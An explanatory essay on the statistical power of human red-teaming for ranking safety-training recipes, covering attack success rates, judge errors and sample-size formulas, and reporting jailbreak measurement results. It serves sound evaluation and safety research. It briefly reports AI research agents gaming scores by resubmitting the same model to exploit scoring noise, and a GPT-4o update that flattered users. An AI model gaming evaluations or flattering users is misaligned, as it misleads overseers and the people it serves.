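# The Statistical Power of Human Red-Teaming for Choosing Among Safety-Training Recipes

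## What must human red-teaming decide when several recipes are left?

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to make it behave in ways its developer has forbidden. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use both people and programs to do this before a major release. Programs are faster and cheaper, so it makes sense to save the human experts for the end, after automated tests have eliminated the weak candidate recipes. Several good ones may still be left, and somebody has to choose among them. Whether attacks by human experts can show which recipe is safest depends largely on how much the recipes differ in safety and how many attacks the developer can afford.

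### Recipes and finalists

A language model first learns from a huge amount of text. Its developer then trains it further to shape how it answers and what it refuses, a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage. The model first imitates good answers written by people or other models. Then it writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects the final model.

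A safety-training recipe fully specifies how a model learns to be safe: the data, the mixture, the weights, the order of the stages and the settings. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that searches for recipes automatically, represents each recipe as four choices: which past attacks to learn from, which training method to use, in what proportions to mix the data, and which numerical settings to train with. The order of the stages also matters. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models to decline both harmful requests and questions they could not answer. When safety training came first, the models refused harmful requests but lost much of their general ability. In the reverse order, they learned both kinds of refusal and kept their general ability.

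Any small change therefore makes a new recipe, and AI agents now produce such changes by the hundred. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten kinds of misbehavior and collected 1,601 training methods. In a separate trial, an agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Shanghai AI Laboratory has used the ReSI search to train its own model, described in the Safin Team's *Safin-1.5* (2026). According to *Athanor* (2026), a paper on automating post-training research, published reports typically document the final recipe and leave out the search that led to it.

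Short trials can narrow the choice of recipes, but only so far. ReSI tries each recipe in a short training run, tests the result on 128 held-out requests, and trains only a shortlist in full. In one recorded round, three recipes for a Qwen model let through 0%, 0% and 0.78% of the attacks, the last figure being a single failure. On a harder test, one recipe let through 16% and the other two 30%, so the recipe with the 16% rate was trained more fully. Its rate on the harder test then rose to 26%, though the data and length of training had both changed. Zheng and colleagues warn that single runs like these do not establish statistical significance.

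Luck can affect which recipes pass a test. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating 39 times, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score from noise in the scoring. Tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the company's standard set of forbidden requests as close to saturated, because recent models pass nearly all of it and it no longer gives a useful signal of small changes in safety.

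Finalists are the recipes that have passed the cheaper tests and are still candidates when human red-teaming begins. By definition, the cheaper tests have failed to separate them.

### Why people come last

A fixed set of test prompts contains only the attacks its creators thought of, and repeated tuning against it can produce a model that does well on that set and little else. A human red-teamer who meets a refusal tries something different. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) concluded from their work on safeguards at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, that automated tests allow quick improvement but relying on them alone risks overfitting to a limited number of cases, so periodic human red-teaming has to complement them.

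An older experiment shows how much the results of fixed tests and human red-teaming can differ. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made nearly 39,000 attacks on four types of model. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they faced. One type was an ordinary language model with added instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. Earlier fixed tests had found those instructions surprisingly effective, but against human attackers the instructed model was not significantly harder to break than the plain one. The models were primitive by today's standards and the attackers were not experts, but a developer relying on the fixed tests alone would have expected a benefit that the human attacks did not detect.

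Developers can also overrule human testers who turn out to be right. In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to its GPT-4o model. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update, found that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it within days. The expert testers were trying the model out rather than attacking it. Still, OpenAI admits that it had only their subjective impressions to weigh against favorable numbers, which is a fair argument for quantifying expert testing where possible.

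No developer is going to red-team 50 recipes at full scale, because it takes too much time and money. Red-teaming for GPT-5 took more than 5,000 hours of work from over 400 outside testers and experts. Anthropic's attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on one version of one safeguard, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign.

### Finding, certifying and ranking

Red-teaming can serve three different purposes. The oldest is to find failures so that the developer can fix them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) stresses this use and the broad awareness it gives of what might go wrong before release, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says existing practice aims primarily to cover the whole range of possible harms. The second purpose is to certify that a particular model is safe enough. Red-teaming results then become evidence in a safety case, which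 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as a structured argument that a system poses an acceptably low level of risk. The third purpose is to rank several candidates and keep the best.

These jobs require attackers to work differently. Someone looking for failures should pursue whatever seems weak, and once an attack has revealed a new failure, repeating it adds little information. Certifying a model means comparing one number with a threshold, regardless of how other recipes perform. Ranking requires equal effort on every candidate and an accurate count of successful attacks, including repeats. If red-teamers discover a weakness in one recipe and spend the rest of the week on it, their work is very useful for finding failures, but it makes that recipe's count useless for comparison. Ranking is also the only one of these jobs that requires enough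 data to detect a difference between candidates.

In practice one campaign often has to do all of this. OpenAI says its GPT-5 campaigns aimed to test specific hypotheses about safety, measure whether the safeguards were sufficient, and provide strong quantitative comparisons with earlier models. The Anthropic work has the same mixture of aims, although it compares safeguards rather than training recipes. The safeguards are classifiers, programs that watch a conversation with the model and block dangerous content, and comparing them poses the same problem. Early attacks exposed two kinds of weakness, and the team redesigned the system to close them. The team later made a certifying claim, reporting that no red-teamer had found a way to draw detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions out of the final version. It also ranked four versions by how often red-teamers found a "high-risk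 vulnerability", an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production version is the most robust. They may be right, but the order of the last three versions rests on two, five and one discovered vulnerabilities, respectively. If the production version were exactly as vulnerable as the exchange classifier appeared to be, 198,000 attempts would find 1.75 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none nearly half the time. The campaigns also ran at different times, with different Claude models behind the safeguards, and the team changed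 the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before the last two campaigns. These problems matter a great deal for ranking the versions, though little for finding failures.

OpenAI designed one of its GPT-5 campaigns as a comparison. Twenty-five people with backgrounds in defense, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help with planning violent attacks. Each message went to both the new model and its predecessor, o3, with the names hidden. The red-teamers rated the new model's answer as safer 65.1% of the time, with a margin of uncertainty of about 1.4 percentage points either way. This ranking is convincing, but the gap was large and the two models differed in much more than their safety training.

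An experiment in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a contest between recipes. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method. One was trained to refuse dangerous requests, and the other to give as much help as it safely could. Automated graders compared them first. Human reviewers then read answers to 2,000 prompts and rated 87% of the refusal-trained version's answers safe, against 90% for the other, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a match. However, the reviewers only read answers and did not attack the models.

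### Success rates and chance

The usual yardstick for ranking is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that a judge, human or automated, counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that red-teaming traditionally supplied descriptions of weaknesses and now increasingly supplies such rates. They also insist that an observed ASR is only an estimate. Behind it is a true rate, the share of attacks that would succeed if the same sort of attackers carried on indefinitely, and the developer wants to compare the true rates. (Two studies may also count different things as an attack or a success, a problem that more data cannot cure.)

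If red-teamers attack two models 100 times each, and the true attack success rates are 10% and 5%, then on average 10 attacks succeed against the first model and 5 against the second. Even if the counts match these averages exactly, they give only imprecise estimates of the true rates. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For 10 successes in 100 the interval is about 5.5% to 17.4%, and for 5 it is about 2.2% to 11.2%.

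The relevant interval for a comparison is the one around the difference. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports such intervals from an automated test of safety instructions for a small Google model. The original instruction had an ASR of 2.40%. One candidate had an ASR of 1.00%, and the interval for the improvement, 0.72 to 2.08 percentage points, excludes zero. Another had an ASR of 1.65%, but its interval runs from an improvement of 1.68 points to a deterioration of 0.18, so the data are compatible with no difference.

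A false positive means finding a difference where the true rates are equal, and researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of that. A false negative means missing a difference that exists. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size. With 100 attacks on each of the two imaginary models, a standard test has a power of about 27%. The study would find no significant difference nearly three times in four, even though one model breaks twice as often as the other. With 500 attacks on each, the power is about 85%.

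A non-significant result is weak evidence of equality unless the study had high power. The GPT-5 system card attributes several small declines in automated safety scores to natural noise because they were not statistically significant. That may well be correct, but a low-powered test would often give the same result even if the declines were real.

### Four finalists

Suppose that a developer has four finalists, A, B, C and D, and hires 20 expert red-teamers. Each of them holds 50 conversations with each recipe. That makes 1,000 conversations per recipe and 4,000 in all, and every conversation counts as one attack, however many messages it contains. The true success rates, which the developer does not know, are these:

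| Recipe | True success rate per conversation | Expected successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 20 |
| B | 1.5% | 15 |
| C | 1.2% | 12 |
| D | 1.0% | 10 |

We first assume that the red-teamers are equally skilled, that conversations are independent, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Real campaigns break all three assumptions, mostly to the developer's disadvantage.

D is the safest recipe, with half A's rate. The expected gap between D and C is only two successes in 1,000 conversations, which is a small number to base a decision on, but over a million hostile conversations after release, choosing C instead of D would lead to about 2,000 more failures. The developer sees only the four counts and has to release one of the recipes. How likely is the developer to choose D based on those counts, and how much safety is lost if it chooses another recipe?

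## When do two attack success rates measure the same thing?

The counts for recipes A, B, C and D can guide a choice only if a success against A means the same as a success against D. Equal numbers of conversations do not guarantee that. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often have the same flaw as a medical trial that compares the share of patients alive two years after starting a new drug with the share alive three years after starting the old one. Such a trial would not be accepted as evidence for the new drug, however many patients took part. They add that the flaw is harder to notice with attack success rates because both numbers have the same name.

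### What a rate estimates

The estimand of a study is the quantity it tries to estimate. For red-teaming, Chouldechova and colleagues define it through a threat model with three parts. The success criterion determines which responses count as harmful. The distribution of goals describes what the attackers want from the model and how often each goal comes up. The conditions are everything else that affects an attack, such as the attackers' knowledge, tools and time. A study also needs an aggregation rule, which turns several tries at a goal into one success or failure.

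For each of the four finalists, the developer could estimate the share of conversations in which an expert like those it hired, pursuing a goal from an agreed list, gets an answer that the developer's policy forbids.

Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that anyone who knew the true values of both estimands would know which recipe is safer. Measurement validity means that the observed rates measure those estimands accurately. Attacking A with requests about fraud and D with requests about biological weapons would break coherence, because one set of goals may be harder than the other. Using the same goals but a judge who cannot tell a harmful answer from a vague one would break validity.

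### One try or several hundred

The aggregation rule matters enormously when successes are rare. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance that at least one of K = 392 attempts succeeds is 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison, re-examined by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which researchers reported an ASR of 89% for their own automated attack and 31% for a rival. Their attack collected 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The rival got only one response per request, so the two rates don't show which attack is better.

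Chouldechova and colleagues then tried using no attack method. They took 160 plain requests from a large study of jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to do what its safety training forbids. They sent each request 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, with the randomness of its answers set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on this model and many had stayed below 60%, although a different judge scored that study's answers.

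Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, got a similar result with an ordinary level of randomness. They put 50 forbidden requests to a Llama 2 model. With one try per request, none of their three automatic judges counted any successes. With 100 tries per request, the ASR was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. Some researchers instead set a stricter threshold over repeated tries, which can sharply lower the ASR of an unchanged attack, according to *The Great Pretender* (2026).

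Even when two recipes get the same number of tries per goal, that number can determine which one looks safer. Suppose each try against recipe X has a 1% chance of success on every goal, while tries against recipe Y always succeed on 2% of goals and never on the rest. With one try per goal, X has an ASR of 1% and Y has 2%. With 50 tries per goal, at least one try succeeds on 39.5% of goals for X and still 2% for Y. X is therefore safer against people who try once, but Y is safer against people who keep trying. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a larger Llama 2 model. At most settings, more randomness left the average single-try success rate at about 20% but gave more requests a small chance of success, so the success rate over 49 tries rose.

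### What counts as one attack

With human attackers, it is less obvious what counts as one trial. An expert may send a hundred messages, basing each one on the last reply. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts this as one trial because the messages are neither independent nor alike. A second trial would require a different person to start from scratch, knowing nothing of the first attempt. Counting each message as a trial would inflate the number of trials from one to a hundred and make the result look far more certain than it is.

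Kaur also shows how easily a rate per prompt can be confused with a rate per response. Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts, about 1.2%, led Claude 2 to produce a response worse than a standard refusal. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were worse than the refusal, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

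In the example of the four finalists, the trial unit is the conversation. The developer could also count by campaign, meaning all 50 conversations that one person holds with one recipe, and record a success if at least one of them breaks it. If every conversation had the same independent chance of success, the rates would be these:

| Recipe | Success rate per conversation | Success rate per campaign | Expected successful campaigns out of 20 |
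|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 63.6% | 12.7 |
| B | 1.5% | 53.0% | 10.6 |
| C | 1.2% | 45.3% | 9.1 |
| D | 1.0% | 39.5% | 7.9 |

A fails twice as often as D per conversation but only 1.6 times as often per campaign, and the developer now has 20 trials per recipe instead of 1,000. Campaigns by different people are much closer to independent than conversations by the same person, because a red-teamer carries what she learns from one conversation into the next. But counting by campaign treats a person who broke D once the same as a person who broke it ten times. The developer can keep the conversation as its unit if the analysis allows for the correlation between one person's attempts.

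### Judges who make mistakes

Somebody, or some program, has to decide whether each attack succeeded. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Let α be the true success rate. Out of n attacks, αn really succeed, and the judge counts TPR × αn of them. The other (1 − α)n fail, and the judge counts FPR × (1 − α)n of those as well. Adding the two and dividing by n gives

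expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally unsafe systems, with half of all attacks succeeding against each. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. Their figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, giving an expected ASR of 46%, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second, giving an expected ASR of 60%. The second system looks clearly worse, though the only difference is in the mix of mistakes the judge makes.

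Under this formula, the expected ASR rises with α if the judge's error rates are the same for every recipe and its TPR is higher than its FPR. Even a poor judge that meets these conditions will put the recipes in the right order, given enough attacks. If the error rates depend on the recipe, the order can be wrong.

Automatic judges can make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on five models and found that one judge agreed especially poorly with the humans on two of the models.

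Using the same judges throughout is a common precaution, but those judges can still make more mistakes on one model than on another. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) overlooks this when it treats judging as a constant because its panel never changes. The panel consists of five AI models, at least four of which must call a response harmful. Using a panel is sensible because individual judges differ so much. Over the same 6,840 attempts, four of the five called between 58.3% and 66.5% harmful, and the fifth only 20.0%.

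A judge's errors may vary less between one developer's recipes than between different companies' models, because the recipes are probably more alike. But the errors can still vary. For example, Yuan and colleagues compared two recipes, and the one aimed at safe help rather than refusal produces more partly helpful answers, which are harder to judge than flat refusals.

### Counting errors when successes are rare

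At a true rate of 50%, false positives distort the result. At 1% they can make up most of it. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automatic judges with human labels on two datasets. The best judge had a false-positive rate of 5.8% on one dataset and 3.9% on the other, where its results imply that it caught about 92% of the real successes. Applied to the running example, the more favorable figures give these expected counts:

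| In 1,000 conversations | Recipe A | Recipe D |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 20 | 10 |
| Real successes the judge counts | 18.4 | 9.2 |
| Failures the judge counts as successes | 38.2 | 38.6 |
| Total count | 56.6 | 47.8 |

D is twice as safe as A, but its count is only 16% lower. The expected gap is about nine successes, and chance typically moves the difference between two such counts by about ten. A real campaign may have fewer false positives, because most failed attacks end in plain refusals that a judge should recognize. But even at a false-positive rate of 1%, more than half of D's counted successes would be false.

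The problem is worse if error rates differ between recipes. If the false-positive rate were 1.0% on A and 1.9% on D, A and D would have almost equal expected counts. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in that rate would be enough to hide the gap between C and D.

For *Escaping Alignment* (2026), researchers hand-labeled a sample of responses from a small Qwen model without knowing what two automatic judges had decided. They estimated that only 14% of the responses one judge had flagged were harmful. On the 20 hardest prompts, they labeled 97 responses that this judge alone had flagged, and only two were harmful. The attack success rate measured on those prompts therefore mostly reflected the judge's errors. Of the responses the other judge flagged, 79% were harmful, but it caught only 30% of the harmful responses that at least one judge had found.

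A developer can correct for such errors by rearranging the formula to α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), but it would need to know the error rates very precisely. Measuring a false-positive rate of 3.9% to within half a percentage point takes about 5,800 hand-labeled failed attacks, and the campaign against the four finalists has only 4,000 conversations. It makes more sense to have people read all 4,000. Reading only the flagged conversations would remove the false positives but would not find successful attacks that the judge missed. *Escaping Alignment* found that three of 96 responses that both judges had labeled harmless were in fact harmful.

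Researchers can also test directly whether judge error favors one side. For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a human annotator relabeled 250 responses from four experimental conditions. Using the human labels would have changed the success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points. The main rankings in that study did not change, but A and D are only one point apart.

### How well do human judges agree?

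Human judges make mistakes too, though recent studies report high agreement between them. The usual measures, such as kappa, equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two experts reached a kappa of 0.94 in *Say It Differently* (2025), and three annotators reached 0.97 on 100 responses in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026). One of Mu's datasets allowed a third label for partial success, and its three annotators scored 0.823 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

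These figures may overstate how reliably annotators can distinguish between finalists. The 100 responses were almost evenly divided between harmful and harmless, so a kappa of 0.97 means that two annotators agreed on about 98.5% of them. At the same rate of disagreement, a campaign against D would produce 15 disputed conversations per 1,000, compared with 10 real successes. Plain refusals should reduce the number of disputes, but the remaining ones could still decide the ranking.

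A check in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) comes closer to the developer's situation. The researchers took two models with similar performance and looked only at prompts on which an automatic judge had rated the two differently. They agreed with the judge 91% of the time on whether an answer was unsafe, and 79% of the time on whether a model had wrongly refused a harmless request.

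A tournament shows how much an attack success rate can depend on who judges the attacks. Amazon (2025) organized it for ten university teams, five building automated attackers and five building safe coding assistants. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) reports one attacker's results from the second round, when it made 200 attacks on each defender. A program that scans code for problems identified some of its successes, and human annotators identified others.

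| Defender | Success rate by program | Success rate by human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 46.0% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 15.5% | 3.0% |

Defender 2 is the safest of the five according to the program but the second worst according to the humans. Defender 1 moves from third place to first. For most defenders, the two rates roughly add up to the overall success rate that Horal and colleagues report, so the program and the people may have counted partly different successes. If so, both columns could be accurate estimates of different quantities, and a developer would have to decide which kind of failure it cares about before judging which assistant was safest.

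### Proving that a break exists

One objection is that red-teaming often doesn't need a rate. A single harmful answer proves that a model can produce it, whatever the sample size or aggregation rule. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and describe much red-teaming as a search for existence proofs, which reveal problems nobody had thought of. They criticize studies that compare numbers.

The objection is right when the goal is to find failures. It is less helpful for choosing among finalists, because skilled attackers will probably break all of them, just as they found a high-risk vulnerability in each version of Anthropic's safeguard. Knowing that all four recipes can be broken does not rank them. If attackers broke three recipes but not the fourth, that would count in the fourth's favor only if they had tried equally hard on each, and the developer would then be comparing rates again.

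### What the finalists must share

All four recipes should face the same goals in the same proportions, and somebody should first check that the goals are forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had classed as prohibited political activity under OpenAI's rules. Complying would clearly break the rules in only one case, while seven requests were borderline and two were harmless. On a list like that, a recipe that refuses everything gets a lower attack success rate than one that follows the policy correctly.

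The budget has to match too, in conversations, messages and working time. Nguyen and colleagues report one attack with a success rate of 32% using a single response per request, and another with 64% using up to 25. When they allowed each at most five responses per request, the rates became 66% and 16%, though they had also changed how the second attack searched, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal. Red-teamers do not have to use identical attacks on every recipe, since they are good at adapting to the target, but they should have the same opportunity to adapt to each one.

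The developer should fix in advance how long a conversation may last and whether the red-teamer continues after a success. Otherwise red-teamers will give up early on a recipe that seems robust and persist with one that seems about to fail. The developer should also test every recipe under the same conditions, including sampling settings, system prompt and any filters, and these should match the planned release.

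Finally, neither the red-teamers nor the judges should know which recipe each model was trained with, and the judges should receive the conversations in mixed order. A judge may still learn to recognize a recipe by its style of refusal, so a second judge should recheck a sample from each recipe, and the report should give separate error rates for A, B, C and D.

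## How many attacks does it take to separate two close rates?

Even if all four finalists face the same goals under the same conditions and the judge makes no mistakes, chance can put the wrong recipe ahead. The closer the true rates are, the more attacks it takes to make that unlikely, and for close, low rates the number is much larger than most people would guess.

The calculations below still assume that attempts are independent. Differences in skill between red-teamers usually increase the number of attacks needed, and having the same people attack every recipe can reduce it.

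### From a gap to a sample size

Score a conversation 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. If success has probability p, the variance of that score is p(1 − p). The observed attack success rate is the average of n such scores, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n. For two recipes with true rates p1 and p2 and n conversations each, the variances add, and the gap between the observed rates has variance

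[p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n

The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far chance moves the observed gap from the true one. For A and D, with 1,000 conversations each, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points and the true gap is 1 point.

A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap will pass that threshold half the time, which means a power of 50%. For 80% power the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. So

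p1 − p2 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of attacks per recipe:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

| True rates | Attacks needed per recipe | Expected successes over both recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 65 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 69 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 70 |
| 1% and 0.8% | 35,000 | 630 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 71 |

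Medical researchers have used slightly different versions of this calculation for decades. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* compares two treatments for broken ankles, where 10% and 5% of patients need a second operation, and calculates that the comparison requires 433 patients per treatment. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula for tests of language models, which reduces to the one above when each model makes one attempt per question and the two sets of results are uncorrelated. In Miller's example, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points requires 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. This is sensible advice for tests of ability, but the gap between two recipes that both fail less than 3% of the time is always smaller than 3 points.

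The conventional target of 80% power is not very demanding, since the study still misses a real difference one time in five. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more attacks. A one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in a direction chosen beforehand, needs fewer attacks than a two-sided test. Kaur calculates that separating 1% from 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided one. A one-sided test may be fair when a new recipe is expected to improve on an old one, but the developer has no such expectation about four finalists.

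### Why safer models are harder to compare

The number of attacks needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) point out in *Statistical primer* that halving the difference to be detected quadruples the sample if the variance stays the same. Comparing 1% with 0.8% instead of 0.5% shrinks the gap from 0.5 to 0.2 percentage points, which multiplies the sample by 6.25. The higher second rate also adds a little variance, which brings the total increase to about 7.5 times.

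If the ratio between the two rates stays fixed, the number of attacks needed to separate them is roughly inversely proportional to the rates, so safer recipes need more attacks to show the same proportional improvement. Suppose both rates fall by a factor of ten. The gap is then ten times smaller, which alone would multiply the sample by 100, but the variance is also about ten times smaller, so the sample must be about ten times larger. Detecting a halving therefore takes 4,670 attacks per recipe from a starting rate of 1% and 47,000 from 0.1%.

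Current models mostly fall in the part of the table that requires many attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. In late 2026 it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. About 290 independent attempts on each model would be enough to separate the two. To tell whether a new recipe had halved Astra's 1.4% rate, OpenAI would need about 3,300 attempts on each version.

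A developer can compare recipes with fewer conversations by hiring better attackers. If they broke A in 20% of conversations and D in 10%, about 200 conversations per recipe would be enough. But stronger attackers may not find the same ratio between the two rates as weaker ones would, or even the same order.

Counting by campaign also raises the rates, to 63.6% for A and 39.5% for D, but separating them takes more conversations because repeat successes within a campaign no longer count. It takes 64 campaigns per recipe, or 3,200 conversations, compared with 2,300 when counting each conversation separately.

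### Counting successes instead of attacks

The last column of the table suggests a rule that is easier to remember than the formula. At low rates 1 − p is close to 1, so p(1 − p) is close to p, and the formula becomes n ≈ 7.85 × (p1 + p2) / (p1 − p2)². The expected number of successes over both recipes is n(p1 + p2), which is therefore about

7.85 × [(p1 + p2) / (p1 − p2)]²

When both rates are low, such as 1% or 0.1%, the total number of successes the study needs depends on the ratio of the rates and not on their size. If one rate is half the other, the term in square brackets is 3, and the study needs about 70 successes. If one is a fifth lower than the other, the term is 9, and the study needs about 630.

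When two equally safe recipes face the same number of attacks, each success is as likely to come from one as from the other, like heads or tails in a fair coin toss. With 70 successes, the expected split is 35 to 35, and chance typically shifts each count by about four. If one recipe has half the success rate of the other, the expected split is 47 to 23, which would rarely arise by chance if the recipes were equally safe. If its rate is only a fifth lower, the expected split is five to four, and it takes hundreds of successes to distinguish that from an even split.

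Fayers and Machin (1995), in *Sample size*, make the same point about cancer trials, where the amount of information depends on the number of deaths rather than the number of patients. They describe a trial of stomach surgery whose planners recruited 400 patients because they needed about 270 deaths. Trials that follow patients over time often use Schoenfeld's formula, which gives the required number of events directly. It gives 65 events to detect a halving and 630 to detect a cut of one fifth, close to the totals above although it is derived differently. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* applies the formula to a heart-failure trial with an expected reduction of about 15% and gets 1,156 events, compared with 1,194 from the coin-toss rule.

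By this rule, the eight vulnerabilities found in the last three versions of Anthropic's safeguard are far too few to rank them.

The rule also suggests planning a campaign around a target number of successful attacks. *Event‐Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials With Recurrent Events* describes trials that set a target number of events and analyze the data when they reach it. A developer could similarly attack two recipes equally often and stop at 70 successes in total. This protects the study's power if the recipes turn out safer than expected, but makes its cost harder to predict. The developer has to fix the total in advance, because stopping whenever the gap looks large would produce many false positives.

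### What a thousand conversations can show

With 1,000 conversations per recipe, the developer has about a 45% chance of finding a significant difference between A and D, even though A fails twice as often. The two recipes together should produce 30 successful attacks, less than half the number the rule requires. For C against D, the power is about 7%. Two identical recipes would show a significant difference 5% of the time, so the comparison of C with D is barely informative. Reaching 80% power would take about 42,700 conversations with each recipe.

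A developer with a fixed budget can solve the formula for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that the study has a good chance of finding. If one recipe has a true rate of 1%, running 1,000 conversations per recipe gives 80% power only if the other recipe's true rate is about 2.7% or higher. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to start from the smallest difference that would change their decision, and to check whether an evaluation can detect it before commissioning one.

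A few safety studies publish the smallest difference they can reliably detect. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests whether AI agents leak private information while using a computer, reports that its 117 cases can detect differences of 11.7 percentage points with 80% power. For smaller groups of cases, it describes the differences without testing them for significance. Most published test sets are too small to reliably detect changes in rare failure rates. Kaur calculated the power of eight of them to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The popular AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has 22.6% power, and the largest set, with 2,100 items, has 59.3%. Those figures are for one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would have less power.

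A recent comparison by Scale, a company that tests models for AI developers, shows that the same set of prompts can be more than enough for one question and too small for another. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company put 1,849 human-written requests for help with cyberattacks to six models. An AI judge marked a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

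About 40 prompts per model would have been enough to separate 44% from 16%. For the two best models, 1,849 prompts are too few unless one model is much safer than the other. A rate under 1% means at most 18 violations. If one model's true rate were 1% and the other's 0.5%, a test of this size would have about 42% power. It would reach 80% power only if the better model's rate were roughly a quarter of the other's. If one model had produced the maximum of 18 violations, the other would have needed seven or fewer for the difference to be significant in an exact test that treats the two sets of answers as independent. Both models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might do somewhat better. There are far too few violations to rank the two models on each of the eight kinds of attack, because each model would have at most about two per kind on average.

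So a buyer can use the set to identify permissive models, but a developer whose two candidates both score under 1% on it learns almost nothing about which is safer.

### Significant results from weak studies

A small study with low power is likely to miss real differences. Gelman and Carlin (2014) show in *Beyond Power Calculations* that the significant differences it does find can also be misleading. A noisy study reaches significance only when the observed gap is big. If the true gap is small, the significant results are the ones in which chance has inflated it, or sometimes reversed it.

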